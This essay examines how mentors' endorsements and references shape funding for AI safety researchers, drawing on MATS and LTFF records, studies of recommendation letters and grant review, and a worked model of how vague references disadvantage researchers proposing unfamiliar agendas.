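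Mentors' references can't be credited with the whole difference, because the fellows had also beaten several hundred other applicants, started the research they wanted to continue, and practised writing a proposal in something close to the fund's own format. Nobody has published a comparison of fellows with similar plans and records but different levels of support from their mentors, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the reference.

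Fifty fellows applied for the extension that ran from April to July 2024, and MATS accepted 36 of them, or 72 per cent. It considered three things:

- the mentor's endorsement
- the quality of the research plan, as graded by selected alumni and other contractors
- whether the fellow had secured independent funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy

MATS valued outside funding partly because it showed that somebody else had evaluated the research. But the LTFF often consulted an applicant's referees, so a mentor's opinion could count twice, once in the endorsement and again in the grant that MATS treated as external evidence. The fund's decision was a useful check only to the extent that its managers had looked at the proposal themselves. Money also seems to have mattered a great deal. The LTFF funded 30 fellows, and five others had arrived with grants they could use. The total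 of 35 is almost exactly the number MATS accepted, though the retrospective doesn't establish that the funded fellows were the ones accepted.

In an older edition of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS described the mentor's influence more bluntly, saying that its executive "(and likely funders)" would ask the mentor for an endorsement and "usually defer to their judgment". The page gives dates for the winter 2026 programme alongside arrangements for summer 2025, so it is hard to tell which cohorts this rule covered. MATS knew what its own executive did, but the word "likely" shows that it was predicting how funders would act.

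The LTFF's record only partly fits that prediction because, according to Zhang, a mentor's enthusiasm alone would not usually have been enough to meet the fund's 2023 bar. By spring 2024 the fund had also become more demanding about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, because other funders were now supporting it. Mechanistic interpretability was the subject of 37 per cent of the winter cohort's talks. A mentor's endorsement could be evidence that a fellow was good at such work, but the area would still be crowded.

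Fellows came to see funding as a bigger obstacle over the winter programme, whereas it had become a smaller one over the previous summer's programme. MATS suggested that this may have been because fewer mentors hired their fellows straight afterwards. It also pointed out that people who have just received a stipend are less likely to be thinking about money. Grant writing, meanwhile, had become the least important obstacle, as fellows had learned how to apply for funding, although less of it was available.

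### Now that the programme pays

MATS now arranges the funding itself. In a guide for applicants published in January 2026, MATS (2026) described a fully funded extension of six to twelve months. It selects fellows for the extension based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of work they submit during the main programme. For winter 2027, MATS asks for a strong research project and a mentor's endorsement, and allows supplementary information. Fellows who want to do the extension remotely need their mentor to endorse that too.

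| Source | What decides acceptance | Who finds the money | How many continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | Mentor's endorsement, graded research plan, outside funding | The fellow, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy | 36 of 50 applicants |
| MATS, January 2026 guide | Mentor's endorsement, double-blind review of programme work | MATS | About 75% of all fellows |
| MATS, winter 2027 rules | Strong project, mentor's endorsement, supplementary information | MATS | About 80% of fellows who apply |

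The percentages in the last two rows have different bases, but the extension has clearly become more common. The 36 people accepted in spring 2024 were 57 per cent of the winter cohort. For autumn 2026, MATS told applicants that over 80 per cent of fellows receive an extension, with a stipend of $7,680 a month and money for computing. Six months of that stipend is $46,080, somewhat more than the LTFF's average grant.

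This arrangement is better for fellows because they don't have to apply to a fund in the middle of a ten- or twelve-week project, or wait two months to learn whether they will have an income. Dozens of fellows are also much less likely to end up competing for one fund's last few hundred thousand dollars, as happened in the summer of 2023. Outside funders can spend their time on applicants who aren't backed by a programme.

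The drawback is that fellows no longer have to persuade an outside fund. Donors to MATS decide whether to support the programme, but let mentors and staff decide who continues. Double-blind review replaces some of the lost scrutiny, since a reviewer who doesn't know whose student wrote a plan can't be swayed by the mentor's name. In a field this small, though, a reviewer might guess the mentor from the topic.

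Many decisions have moved in this way. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If three quarters of those fellows continue, MATS will have given about 90 extensions from that cohort, and it runs more than one cohort a year. By comparison, the LTFF made 141 grants across all its fields in the eleven months to March 2024.

MATS's funding of extensions may also affect fellows who don't continue. When fellows had to find their own money, not continuing might only have meant that they couldn't get a grant. Now that MATS pays and roughly three quarters of fellows continue, a funder may wonder why an applicant didn't. The applicant may have taken a job, returned to a PhD or never applied for an extension. A short note from the mentor could explain this, which gives the mentor's opinion some influence on funding even for people who leave the programme.

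### What completing a fellowship shows on its own

A funder who sees MATS on an applicant's CV and has no reference can tell that the applicant got through a competitive selection. The funder would need to know the stream to judge how competitive it was. Even then, an acceptance rate of 2.6 per cent might mean that the mentor was very demanding or just very popular. For 95 per cent of the winter 2023–24 mentors, another fellow would have taken time away from their own work, so they had good reason to choose carefully. But mentors choose people who will be useful on their own projects, and a useful contributor may not be ready to run a project alone.

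Evidence about the training is weaker. Fellows in that cohort rated their own research taste, the ability to choose and adjust a research direction, 1.35 points higher on a ten-point scale at the end than at the beginning, but these were self-assessments and MATS had no comparison group. The median fellow also knew five more professionals they could ask for advice, which helps a career and makes it easier to find referees.

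Research output is the easiest thing for a funder to check, but most of it arrives late. Many fellows told MATS that the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could readily assess. By the end of the 2024 extension, about 75 per cent had published something, counting papers, blog posts and code. MATS also gives 57 per cent as the share with peer-reviewed or conference papers, but describes it in one place as a share of the whole cohort and in another as a share of those who had published. The surveys behind the retrospective had only 16 and 18 respondents.

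A mentor's endorsement is most useful to a funder at the end of the main programme, when the fellow has a half-finished project and perhaps no paper. A year later, the funder can read the paper and needs the mentor mainly to explain who did what. Knowing that a fellow finished the extension adds almost nothing to knowing they were selected for it, since none of the 36 people in the 2024 extension dropped out.

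Mentors are less able to judge how someone works alone. They were less involved during the extension, so a reference written afterwards may rest largely on the earlier, more closely supervised weeks. Former fellows advised their successors to have a plan for a mentor's absence. About five months after the extension, a third of the 18 people who answered the later survey were doing independent research, which requires working alone, and three were unemployed. Being a fellow didn't guarantee good references either. One person finishing the winter programme still listed letters of recommendation and connections with senior researchers as an obstacle.

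### Applying with one's own proposal

MATS used to let people apply with their own research proposals instead of under a mentor. MATS warned on its older page that this route was "likely to be more selective", though it was willing to accept outstanding applicants. It gave no acceptance rate or reason. One plausible reason is that applicants with a mentor's backing already had someone to supervise and judge the project, while for anyone else MATS would have had to find such a person or do without one.

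The winter 2027 rules don't mention this option. An originator can still apply to the nearest stream, but would have to persuade its mentor to take on a different project, and the mentor has few places and their own research agenda.

The closest current equivalent is the MATS Residency, which MATS announced in August 2026. It takes up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months. One of its three tracks, Incubation, is for people founding a new agenda or organisation, and MATS says it is not for those who want to join or extend an existing one. MATS asks Incubation applicants to explain what is new about their direction, what they would test in the first 90 days and what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project. Applicants also send a work sample and name two referees.

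At the end of each block of research in the MATS Residency, a panel of staff and advisers reviews the evidence the resident has produced, according to MATS's *How it works*. No mentor's approval decides whether the work continues. Referees still matter at the start, particularly for the Anchor track, a two-year staff research post. They must have directly supervised or evaluated the applicant's work, so a former fellowship mentor would be an obvious choice. The Residency is meant for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, so it won't help those who are just starting out. Its first residents are due to begin in early 2027.

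PIBBSS, which runs research programmes in AI alignment, offers a shorter alternative for people with a background in mathematics. Its 2026 call describes a six-week residency in London with a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000. Residents work with an established researcher as their mentor, but the project builds on their own research background and is meant to produce a fully developed research proposal. Residents could then take that proposal to a funder, and would have a mentor who had seen it develop.

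## How well references predict research results

References may be more useful as warnings than as predictions of research results. Someone who has worked with an applicant may know that they faked data in an earlier job, mistreated colleagues, or took a previous grant and produced nothing, none of which a fund manager is likely to learn from the proposal. One credible report of fraud can be enough to decide against an applicant, while praise usually has only a small effect. But researchers have mostly studied how well references predict success, and nearly all of their evidence comes from outside AI safety.

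### Adverse selection

Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, described promising-sounding applications that the LTFF or another central funder had turned down. ("Longtermist" funders try to improve the long-run future.) Zhang changed some details and merged some cases to protect the people involved. In one case, a fellow fund manager had heard rumours about an applicant, and Zhang investigated and refused to recommend the grant. Zhang wrote that such enquiries can uncover plagiarism, faked data, harm to colleagues or broken contracts. In another case, a different grantmaker had already rejected the applicant and told Zhang they seriously doubted the project lead's competence in a sensitive field.

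Other cases concerned the research itself. An academic presented a line of work as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common in that subfield. Several community members endorsed another applicant, but Zhang and colleagues read the proposal carefully and could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Perhaps the most common reason on the list was that the fund had supported the applicant before and the results were mediocre.

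The damaging information in these cases came from fellow managers, other funders, the fund's own records and experts Zhang had found, not from referees the applicants had named. An applicant with something to hide won't list the colleague who knows about it, so references protect a funder from misconduct mainly when the funder chooses whom to ask.

Adverse selection happens when the projects still looking for money are worse than they appear, because better-informed funders have already taken many of the good ones and passed over the bad. Suppose 100 proposals all look convincing, but ten hide a serious problem. The first funder asks around, identifies eight of the ten, and funds 60 sound projects plus the two bad ones it missed. That leaves 38 proposals, eight of them bad. A second funder who reads only the proposals now has a 21 per cent chance of picking a bad one, up from 10 per cent.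 Some donors have put themselves in the second funder's position. They told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would, and they could do it faster. The LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

Other funders often didn't think to ask the LTFF why it had rejected someone. The LTFF could have warned them by publishing its reasons, but Zhang thought this would often be unwise or unethical. Some of the information was private, and writing it up took time. Public criticism could also discourage good applicants or lead other funders to copy a subjective judgement.

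An originator has reason to worry about funders who take adverse selection too seriously. A proposal in an unfamiliar direction will probably collect some rejections because nobody felt able to judge it. If the next funder treats those rejections as a sign of hidden trouble, the originator is penalized again for being hard to evaluate. Zhang's post warns against assuming that every unfunded project is flawed, and notes that grantmakers who coordinate closely may make the same mistakes. Caution can also be wasted. Zhang once began looking into some mildly worrying signs in an applicant's history, then learned that another funder had already made the grant, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later became reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true.

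A commenter from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects directly, doubted that screening deserved much effort. If one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest nothing, a funder who backs them all ends up 600 ahead. If instead two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, backing them all loses 1,000, and careful filtering becomes important. The commenter thought the first case was closer to reality. Another reader objected that a bad grant can do lasting damage, whereas an investor in start-ups can lose only the money. For an individual who wants six months to study neural networks, the first case seems more realistic to me, but a reference check for honesty takes little effort in either.

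### Letters of recommendation

Psychologists have studied recommendation letters mainly in university admissions. Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones pooled the existing studies in a 2014 meta-analysis, which NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) summarises. Letters predicted later outcomes weakly and generally added little to test scores and grades. They did improve predictions of whether graduate students finished their degrees, which the researchers thought depended more on motivation, but only slightly. The largest analysis covered 16 studies and most covered five or six, so the estimates are rough.

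A weak correlation between references and later success can still be useful. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration and not an estimate for alignment research, and that both roughly follow a bell curve. About 60 per cent of people with above-median references would then get above-median results, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. A funder choosing between two otherwise similar applicants should use that advantage. References are less helpful to funders who hope to find a few exceptional researchers. On the same assumptions, only about 22 per cent of people with the best tenth of references would be in the best tenth for results, and the other 78 per cent of top performers would have had less impressive references.

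Criticism may be more informative than praise. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) found that very few features of a letter predicted how students at one institution performed. Being rated "the best" among peers and having a letter from an employer or supervisor were each associated with election to an honour society. Comments that were not positive were associated with finishing at the bottom of the class.

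Letters for new PhDs are closer to what an alignment funder receives, because the writer has usually supervised the person's research. Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, analysed 6,362 letters for 2,227 candidates who had applied to a large American policy institution. In a "top recommendation", the writer recommended the candidate to a top-20 department. After adjustment for the candidate's field, university and other characteristics, a top recommendation was associated with a 17-percentage-point higher chance of a first job in such a department, compared with an average chance of 6 per cent. It was also associated with 0.53 more papers in the top 100 journals over the next few years, compared with an average of 0.79.

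Part of this link may come from the letter itself helping the candidate. Some professors write warmer letters than others, whoever the student is. Hirtle and Kovner used these differences to estimate how much a better letter helps a candidate of the same ability, and the effect was about as large as before. They suggest that a strong letter brings more interviews, and that interviews and talks lead to better jobs and better papers. Their method assumes that generous professors don't have better students, which they think is reasonable but cannot prove.

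The same problem would be worse in alignment funding. A mentor's endorsement helps someone get a grant, and the grant pays for the months they spend writing a paper. An applicant without an endorsement may go back to a software job and publish nothing. Anyone who later compared the two applicants would find that endorsements predicted research output very well, even if the mentor had picked names at random.

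Hirtle and Kovner also found that letters for Asian candidates were 30 to 40 per cent less likely to contain a top recommendation, and that letters for women were less likely to contain one too. Funders who rely on references may unknowingly carry these differences into their decisions.

The referee's experience also matters. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) studied 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD programme. Each applicant had at least three referees, who wrote letters and gave ratings on a five-point scale. Referees often disagreed about the same person, but a score combining the ratings with the content of the letters was related to who got a good academic job five or six years later. Test scores were also related to getting a good job, but not once the researchers accounted for which PhD programme the person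 had attended.

Referees who wrote for several applicants were more discriminating than those who wrote for only one, who gave the highest marks more often. This makes sense, since someone who has recommended ten people has had to decide which of them is best. A MATS mentor who has supervised several cohorts can make the same comparison, and a funder can check how that mentor's earlier recommendations turned out. An originator's referee may never have written to an alignment funder before, which makes even an honest letter harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues point out that experienced referees are scarce, so access to one depends partly on where a person has studied or worked.

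### Reviewers who know the subject best

A mentor often judges the proposal as well as the person, and the closest evidence on judging proposals comes from grant review. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) asked whether reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, were better or worse judges of work close to their own. They might know more about such work but also favour it.

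Li separated better information from bias by looking at which applicants gained. A reviewer with better information should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, because that reviewer can tell them apart. A biased reviewer should help applicants in the favoured area whether they are strong or weak. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

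The comparison required a measure of quality for rejected applications as well as funded ones. Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, explains that applicants for these large grants needed so many preliminary results that they often published the work even if the NIH turned them down. Li matched almost 100,000 applications to papers that the same applicants published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them, and counted the papers' citations.

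Related reviewers might simply have cited better scientists, so Li also used the fact that permanent committee members had more influence than temporary ones, despite similar scientific qualifications. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Reviewers favoured their own area, but Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) reports that a related permanent member also made the committee over 50 per cent more sensitive to an application's quality.

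On balance, the NIH gained slightly from letting these reviewers take part. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 per cent. Li writes in the published abstract that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so the finding is not strong support for using insiders.

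A mentor is closer to the applicant's work than a reviewer who once cited it. The mentor has watched the research happen and has often helped design it, so he or she should be both better informed and more biased. Li's result doesn't show which effect would be larger. NIH committees also had dozens of members who could discount an enthusiast's view, whereas at the LTFF often only one manager heard from the mentor.

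More recent evidence suggests where the errors occur. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) studied 72 reviewers and 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research. They measured a reviewer's expertise on a proposal by how closely its text resembled the reviewer's own publications, and they followed the funded projects for at least five years.

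Reviewers' scores as a whole predicted results poorly, but the scores of the reviewers closest to the topic did much better. Proposals that one of these experts placed a fifth of the way further down the ranking went on to produce about 20 per cent fewer publications and 63 per cent fewer citations. Non-experts' scores did not reliably predict results. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, but their opinions were no more accurate. An alignment funder should therefore care more about whether a referee knows the specific problem than about the referee's fame.

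Experts were also too generous. Their low scores were generally accurate, but they made large errors when they gave high ones. Franzoni and colleagues could not establish why, but experts may overrate the importance of their own field, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, or deliberately promote work in their area. Funders should somewhat discount a mentor's high praise for a student's plan, but should probably believe any doubts the mentor expresses.

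Unlike Li, Franzoni and colleagues could see outcomes only for the proposals that won funding, about 17 per cent of the total. This weakens their results, because funded proposals with bad scores must have had something else in their favour. They corrected for this statistically, using the fact that busy reviewers made funding decisions noisier without changing the research that followed. They also couldn't rule out that experts received proposals whose results were easier to predict. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* addresses this second problem with a trial that assigns proposals to reviewers at random. The trial is registered to run in December 2025 and January 2026, and its main outcome is the size of reviewers' prediction errors.

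### Evidence from alignment research

MATS has collected checkable forecasts from mentors. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, they judged what 56 fellows could achieve within a year. According to MATS, the mentors thought 77 per cent could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41 per cent could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 16 per cent could found a new safety research organisation.

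The word "could" makes these forecasts hard to score. If a fellow takes a policy job and never submits a paper, that doesn't prove the mentor wrong. The publication figures MATS later gathered are too imprecise to show whether the mentors were right. A better test would be to ask each mentor for the probability that a named fellow will publish a first-author conference paper within 18 months, then check whether the fellow did. If about 80 per cent of the fellows given an 80 per cent chance published, funders would know that the mentor was well calibrated.

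In 2021, Nuño Sempere reviewed the LTFF's early grantees. Such a review can show whether grants led to anything useful, but not whether references helped the fund choose, because it leaves out the people the fund rejected. If most grantees did well, the fund may have chosen wisely, or most applicants may have been good. MATS has a similar problem. It says it would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admit a weak one, but while mentors will eventually notice the weak participants they admit, they may never hear again of the strong ones they rejected.

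Li's study compares funded with rejected applicants, but its method would be hard to apply to independent alignment researchers. NIH applicants usually had a laboratory and nearly finished research. Independent researchers may need the grant to do the work at all, so a rejection could change the outcome the study would measure.

The LTFF's bar for funding has changed over time, which may offer a way round this. Someone with an average score of 2.3 could have received a grant in mid-2022 but not in mid-2023. Comparing what applicants with that score from each period had produced two years later would give a rough estimate of the effect of funding, provided that scores meant the same thing in both years. To test references as well, a fund manager would write down a score before contacting the referee and another afterwards, and the fund would later check which score better matched the applicant's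 work. Recording the scores would take a few seconds per application, but the fund would also have to follow up the people it turned down.

### The case for standardised mentor evaluations

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about what AI safety organisations need. The interviewees gave little weight to generic academic references, and one complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave much more weight to evaluations from known safety researchers with good calibration. Organisations learned more from working with someone directly, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from interviews or even publications.

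The resulting proposal, published in 2026, was that mentors should give fellows a structured evaluation at the end of a programme, covering qualities such as research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence. This would make it harder for mentors to avoid specifics by giving general praise. It would also let a funder see when someone runs experiments quickly but struggles to choose them, which matters if that person is about to spend six months working alone. NeoAcademic similarly recommends giving each ordinary letter a numerical score and averaging it with the other evidence instead of relying on an overall impression.

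The interviews show that people in the field want such evaluations, but not that the evaluations would predict anything. MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and most of the interviewees' concerns were about hiring. An employer can supervise a new researcher who turns out to need help, but someone who funds an independent researcher usually can't. Organisations also told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision, so a mentor who fills in the "independence" box after ten weeks may be guessing.

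If fellows carry their own evaluation forms from one application to the next, mentors will be tempted to give everybody high marks. Many occasional referees gave top marks in the admissions system that Bai and colleagues studied, even though applicants did not see their ratings. A programme could ask mentors to rank their fellows, send the results directly to funders with the fellow's permission, and publish how each mentor's past ratings compared with later results. Publishing those track records would matter most, because a standard form makes mentors' opinions comparable but does not make them accurate.

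People do not routinely check whether predictions hold up. When a reader asked about those in a 2024 report on the same subject, the reply was that MATS Research had not explicitly assessed them.

### Conflicts of interest

In alignment research, the person who knows an applicant's work best may be their mentor, co-author and friend, and may also know the fund manager. These ties make the reference better informed, but they also give the mentor reasons to be kind. The mentor also has an interest in the grant itself, because it can pay a former student to work on the mentor's agenda for another six months.

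Larger funders deal with conflicts of interest through recusal. Franzoni and colleagues report that committee members at the Novo Nordisk Foundation must declare possible conflicts, and that anyone with one may take no part in the decision. The foundation can then give the proposal to another member. But a fund with a few part-time managers may have nobody else who understands the proposal.

In its early years the LTFF used an informal version of the same rule. Managers voted in a shared spreadsheet, where they described their own possible conflicts in comments and could flag ones they suspected in colleagues. The other managers then decided whether the person should withdraw from the vote, and had always agreed with that person's own view. This may mean that managers were candid about their conflicts, or that they didn't like to overrule one another. If a conflicted manager's vote had affected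 the result, the fund disclosed the conflict when it published the grant, and sometimes added an assessment by a manager with more distance. Any manager could also veto a grant.

These rules applied to the people who voted. A mentor who gives a reference has no vote to withdraw, but may influence the score more than any colleague of the investigating manager. Funders could ask referees whether they expect to supervise the work, co-author it or use its results. They could also ask someone outside the mentor's group about the proposed work, as Zhang asked a scientist about the academic's supposedly new line of research.

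The LTFF's closure raised a different conflict of interest. Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had founded Lightcone Commons, which would distribute most of the remaining money. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says Lightcone agreed to waive its 3 per cent platform fee and 2 per cent evaluator fee on the LTFF's contribution. On $2.8 million, the fees would have been $140,000. The reader who expected friends and former colleagues to receive some of the money approved of the waiver but thought bias in choosing recipients was the bigger problem.

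Stricter recusal would reduce that bias, but Li told Kellogg Insight that if scientists who work closely together can't review each other's work, "You lose too much information." Li also worried that people who expect reviewers to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research or their applications. A study of funding decisions would miss a researcher who heard that a fund mostly supports its managers' friends and decided not to apply.

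## Whether endorsement favours established agendas over unfamiliar ones

Newcomers who expect to struggle without references can stay in the field by working on something an established researcher already leads, so that somebody can vouch for them. If enough people do this, funders who rely on endorsements will push research towards established agendas without meaning to.

### How bias could arise even if nobody dislikes new ideas

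A mentor who has spent years on an agenda knows which of its problems are hard, which shortcuts fail and what a good result looks like, so they can judge a student's work on it quite precisely. If the same student proposes something unfamiliar, the mentor may only be able to tell a funder that the student is bright and the idea sounds interesting. Li's study of the NIH supports this, since reviewers there were better informed about projects in their own area, though also more biased towards them.

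A funder who wants to predict results should trust the precise reference more, and the difference matters most when the funding bar is high.

Newcomers can see when endorsement favours established agendas and plan around it. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution may decide not to enter a "clubby" field. A less drastic response is to enter the field but choose a popular topic.

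Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety research is concentrated in a few clusters, partly because the community is small and close-knit. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his new team, told the magazine that it was much easier to deal with someone he already knew than with a stranger. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers associated with it. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability, attributed its appeal in 2024 partly to students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

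These are opinions, and the article doesn't count how many people work on each area. Popularity can also count against an area. The LTFF became more demanding about mechanistic interpretability once other funders supported it, and Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own work in that area.

### A worked example

Economists call this kind of unequal treatment statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory in the early 1970s to explain how employers could treat equally able groups of workers differently without disliking either. In one version, test scores predict performance less well for one group, so employers give that group's scores less weight.

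References can take the place of test scores. Suppose applicants' true quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that this is equally so for mentors' students and for originators. The funder can't see quality. It sees a reference score, *s*, which equals true quality plus a random error, and it estimates quality as

50 + *r*(*s* − 50), where *r* = 100 / (100 + error variance).

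The 100 is the variance of true quality (10 squared). If references contained no error, *r* would be 1 and the funder would take them at face value. As the error grows, *r* falls towards zero and the funder's estimate for every applicant moves towards the average. The funder makes a grant when its estimate of an applicant's quality is at least 60.

Suppose the error in a reference score has a standard deviation of 5 for a mentor's student. Then *r* is 0.8, and the student needs a score of at least 62.5 to reach the bar. A student whose true quality is 70 will score that high about 93 per cent of the time. For an originator, whose referee is less sure how to judge the work, suppose the standard deviation is 15. Then *r* is about 0.31, and the originator needs a score of at least 82.5. An originator whose true quality is 70 will score that high only about 20 per cent of the time.

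| Who applies | Bar | Students funded (error of 5) | Originators funded (error of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants of quality 70 | 60 | 93% | 20% |
| Applicants of quality 50 | 60 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Everyone | 60 | 13% | 4% |
| Everyone | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone | 40 | 87% | 96% |

The funder in this example applies the same rule to everyone and has no opinion about novelty. Its estimates are right on average, because the people it rates at 60 have an average quality of 60. But excellent originators still lose most of their grants, and average ones occasionally get one by luck.

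More references would help, but the funder would need nine independent referees, each with an error of 15, to learn as much as it does from one mentor with an error of 5.

The example also shows why a talented newcomer might give up a better idea. Suppose the newcomer would do work of quality 70 on a mentor's agenda but 85 on their own idea, which would put them far ahead of almost everyone in the pool. Funders would support the newcomer's idea 57 per cent of the time and the mentor's agenda 93 per cent of the time. A newcomer who needs the grant to pay rent could reasonably choose the mentor's agenda. Funders would then see fewer unfamiliar proposals and get less practice at judging them, so their errors would stay large.

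### When vague references help

Originators are at a disadvantage only when the bar is above average. With a bar of 50, the funder supports half of each group. With a bar of 40, it supports almost all originators, because a vague bad reference isn't convincing enough to rule anyone out. The LTFF's acceptance rate was 19.3 per cent in 2023–24, which implies a bar well above average.

An anonymous contributor to *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* argued for a low funding bar. The field had only about 200 researchers at the time, and the contributor pointed out that removing the worst 5 per cent would remove only about ten people. They wanted to fund anyone who could understand the concepts and was willing to really try, and to raise the bar only if something like 10,000 people were working on alignment. They calculated that $10 billion would pay for more than 166,000 years of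 work at $60,000 a year. But the $10 billion was an estimate of all the money effective altruists might be able to draw on, which was far more than safety organisations had to spend.

A funder looking for rare, very large successes has a different reason to like uncertainty. Suppose it rates a student and an originator at 60. The student's true quality is probably close to that, while the originator's could be much higher or lower. The chance that true quality exceeds 75 is about 3.6 per cent for the originator and 0.04 per cent for the student. If only work above 75 matters much, the funder should choose the originator, even if it rates the originator at 55. But a student with a glowing, precise reference and an estimate of 70 has a 13 per cent chance of exceeding 75, so the funder should choose that student over the originator.

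The original assumption that both groups vary equally in quality may also be wrong. Unfamiliar directions could include more very bad and very good work. If originators' true quality had a standard deviation of 15 instead of 10, the funder should discount their references less, and would fund 17 per cent of originators compared with 13 per cent of students.

Whether vague references hurt originators therefore depends on what the funder wants. A fund that wants dependable six-month projects will mostly choose students, but one that wants a few breakthroughs and can tolerate many failures has reason to back more originators than their references alone would justify.

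### The critics of credentials

In the *Interviews*, JJ Hepburn, who ran an organisation that supported newcomers to AI safety, described people who are capable "but unassessably so", meaning that they could do good work but nobody deciding on their application can tell. He also thought reviewers concentrate on avoiding false positives, meaning grants to people who turn out badly. In the worked example, the funder turns down 80 per cent of originators of quality 70 and never finds out that it was wrong about them. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, said in the same collection that it was hard to get funded without personal recommendations.

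A commenter on the interviews raised a stronger objection. One interviewee had described the usual route into the field as an undergraduate degree, a master's in machine learning and then a PhD. The commenter thought this route might make sense for people who would work under lead researchers, but was "totally insane" as a filter on those trying to solve very hard problems in a field with no agreed methods. The commenter argued that funders who use credentials at all signal to ambitious young people that they won't pay for anything strange. The commenter also thought funders should be much more willing to turn down someone with a PhD and boring ideas.

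The reply, apparently from Hepburn, conceded that university credentials should not be the filter, but said that assessing people takes a lot of work and that reviewers use credentials because they are easy to check and everyone understands them. Mentors' endorsements have the same attraction. But a doctorate shows that someone can finish a long research project of some kind, whereas a mentor's most precise praise concerns work on the mentor's own agenda, a difference that matters to an originator. On the other hand, a ten-week fellowship takes much less time than a PhD.

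*How to turn money into AI safety?* raises a related worry about internships at research organisations. Internships could let people who haven't followed the usual academic path demonstrate their skill, but not if all the places go to applicants with ordinary academic credentials and no "weirdness points". The post also accepts that funders have good reason to want credible signals of skill.

One interviewee in the *Interviews* questioned whether senior researchers know best. In a field whose basic ideas aren't yet settled, experience may not bring much insight. The worked example assumes that mentors judge their own agenda accurately. If they are wrong about what matters, their references may be precise about how well a student carries out the plan but quite misleading about the plan's value.

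A funder could try to compensate for a vague reference by judging the idea itself, but Parikh doubted that grantmakers without many years of experience in an area could easily become convinced of overlooked or "low status" ideas. He added in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that their past commitments to the community make it hard to change course quickly. That difficulty would affect a researcher whose proposal implies that the funder's previous grants backed the wrong approach.

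Hepburn and the commenter described a real difficulty but didn't show how common it was. A 2019 discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, contains an example. A reader wondered why most of the LTFF's independent AI safety grantees had little or no online presence, when the reader would most like to fund people who wrote interesting posts and comments. One person the reader named replied that they had applied once, half-heartedly, and the fund had declined. They said they had no references because they didn't know many people in the research community, and suspected that people who work out their ideas online are slightly more isolated than average.

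In another reply, someone who was apparently a fund manager said the fund was usually excited when an active online contributor applied but had received relatively few such applications. The fund had learned of some of its grantees through one person's networking. The reader's list also included John Wentworth, who later became an LTFF grantee and a MATS mentor. At least one stranger had spotted him from his public writing alone.

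### Two grants that don't fit the pattern

If endorsement always favoured agendas the funder already liked, Oliver Habryka would not have recommended the LTFF's grants to Alexander Turner and Vanessa Kosoy.

The fund's earlier grants to Turner had paid for research on why AI systems might seek power and how to stop them causing unwanted side effects, and had topped up a fellowship at a Berkeley research centre. The $220,000 was for a year of work on shard theory, an account of how training shapes a system's values, and on interpreting systems trained by trial and error. Habryka disagreed with Turner's direction, and he wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he frequently disagreed with the direction of alignment research he was evaluating.

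Habryka cited the quality of Turner's past work and his contributions to online discussions and private conversations, but no references. Habryka thought Turner's recent work on steering language models was an obvious thing to try. He regretted the overly academic presentation of the power-seeking results, which had led people to overestimate their strength. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, describing a grant the same team made to Turner, also cites his record and adds that he had mentored promising researchers and already produced one paper from the grant.

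Habryka could assess Turner without a sponsor because he had several years of Turner's work to read. Someone proposing their first unfamiliar idea has no such record. Turner's case also shows how quickly an outsider's direction can become established. By 2023 he was mentoring at MATS, where his endorsement could help others get funding to work on topics he liked.

References mattered more for Kosoy, who applies mathematical learning theory to alignment, because Habryka's own view of the quality of her work was "primarily indirect". He guessed that her research would mainly expose confusions and mistaken assumptions, and so help others choose between approaches.

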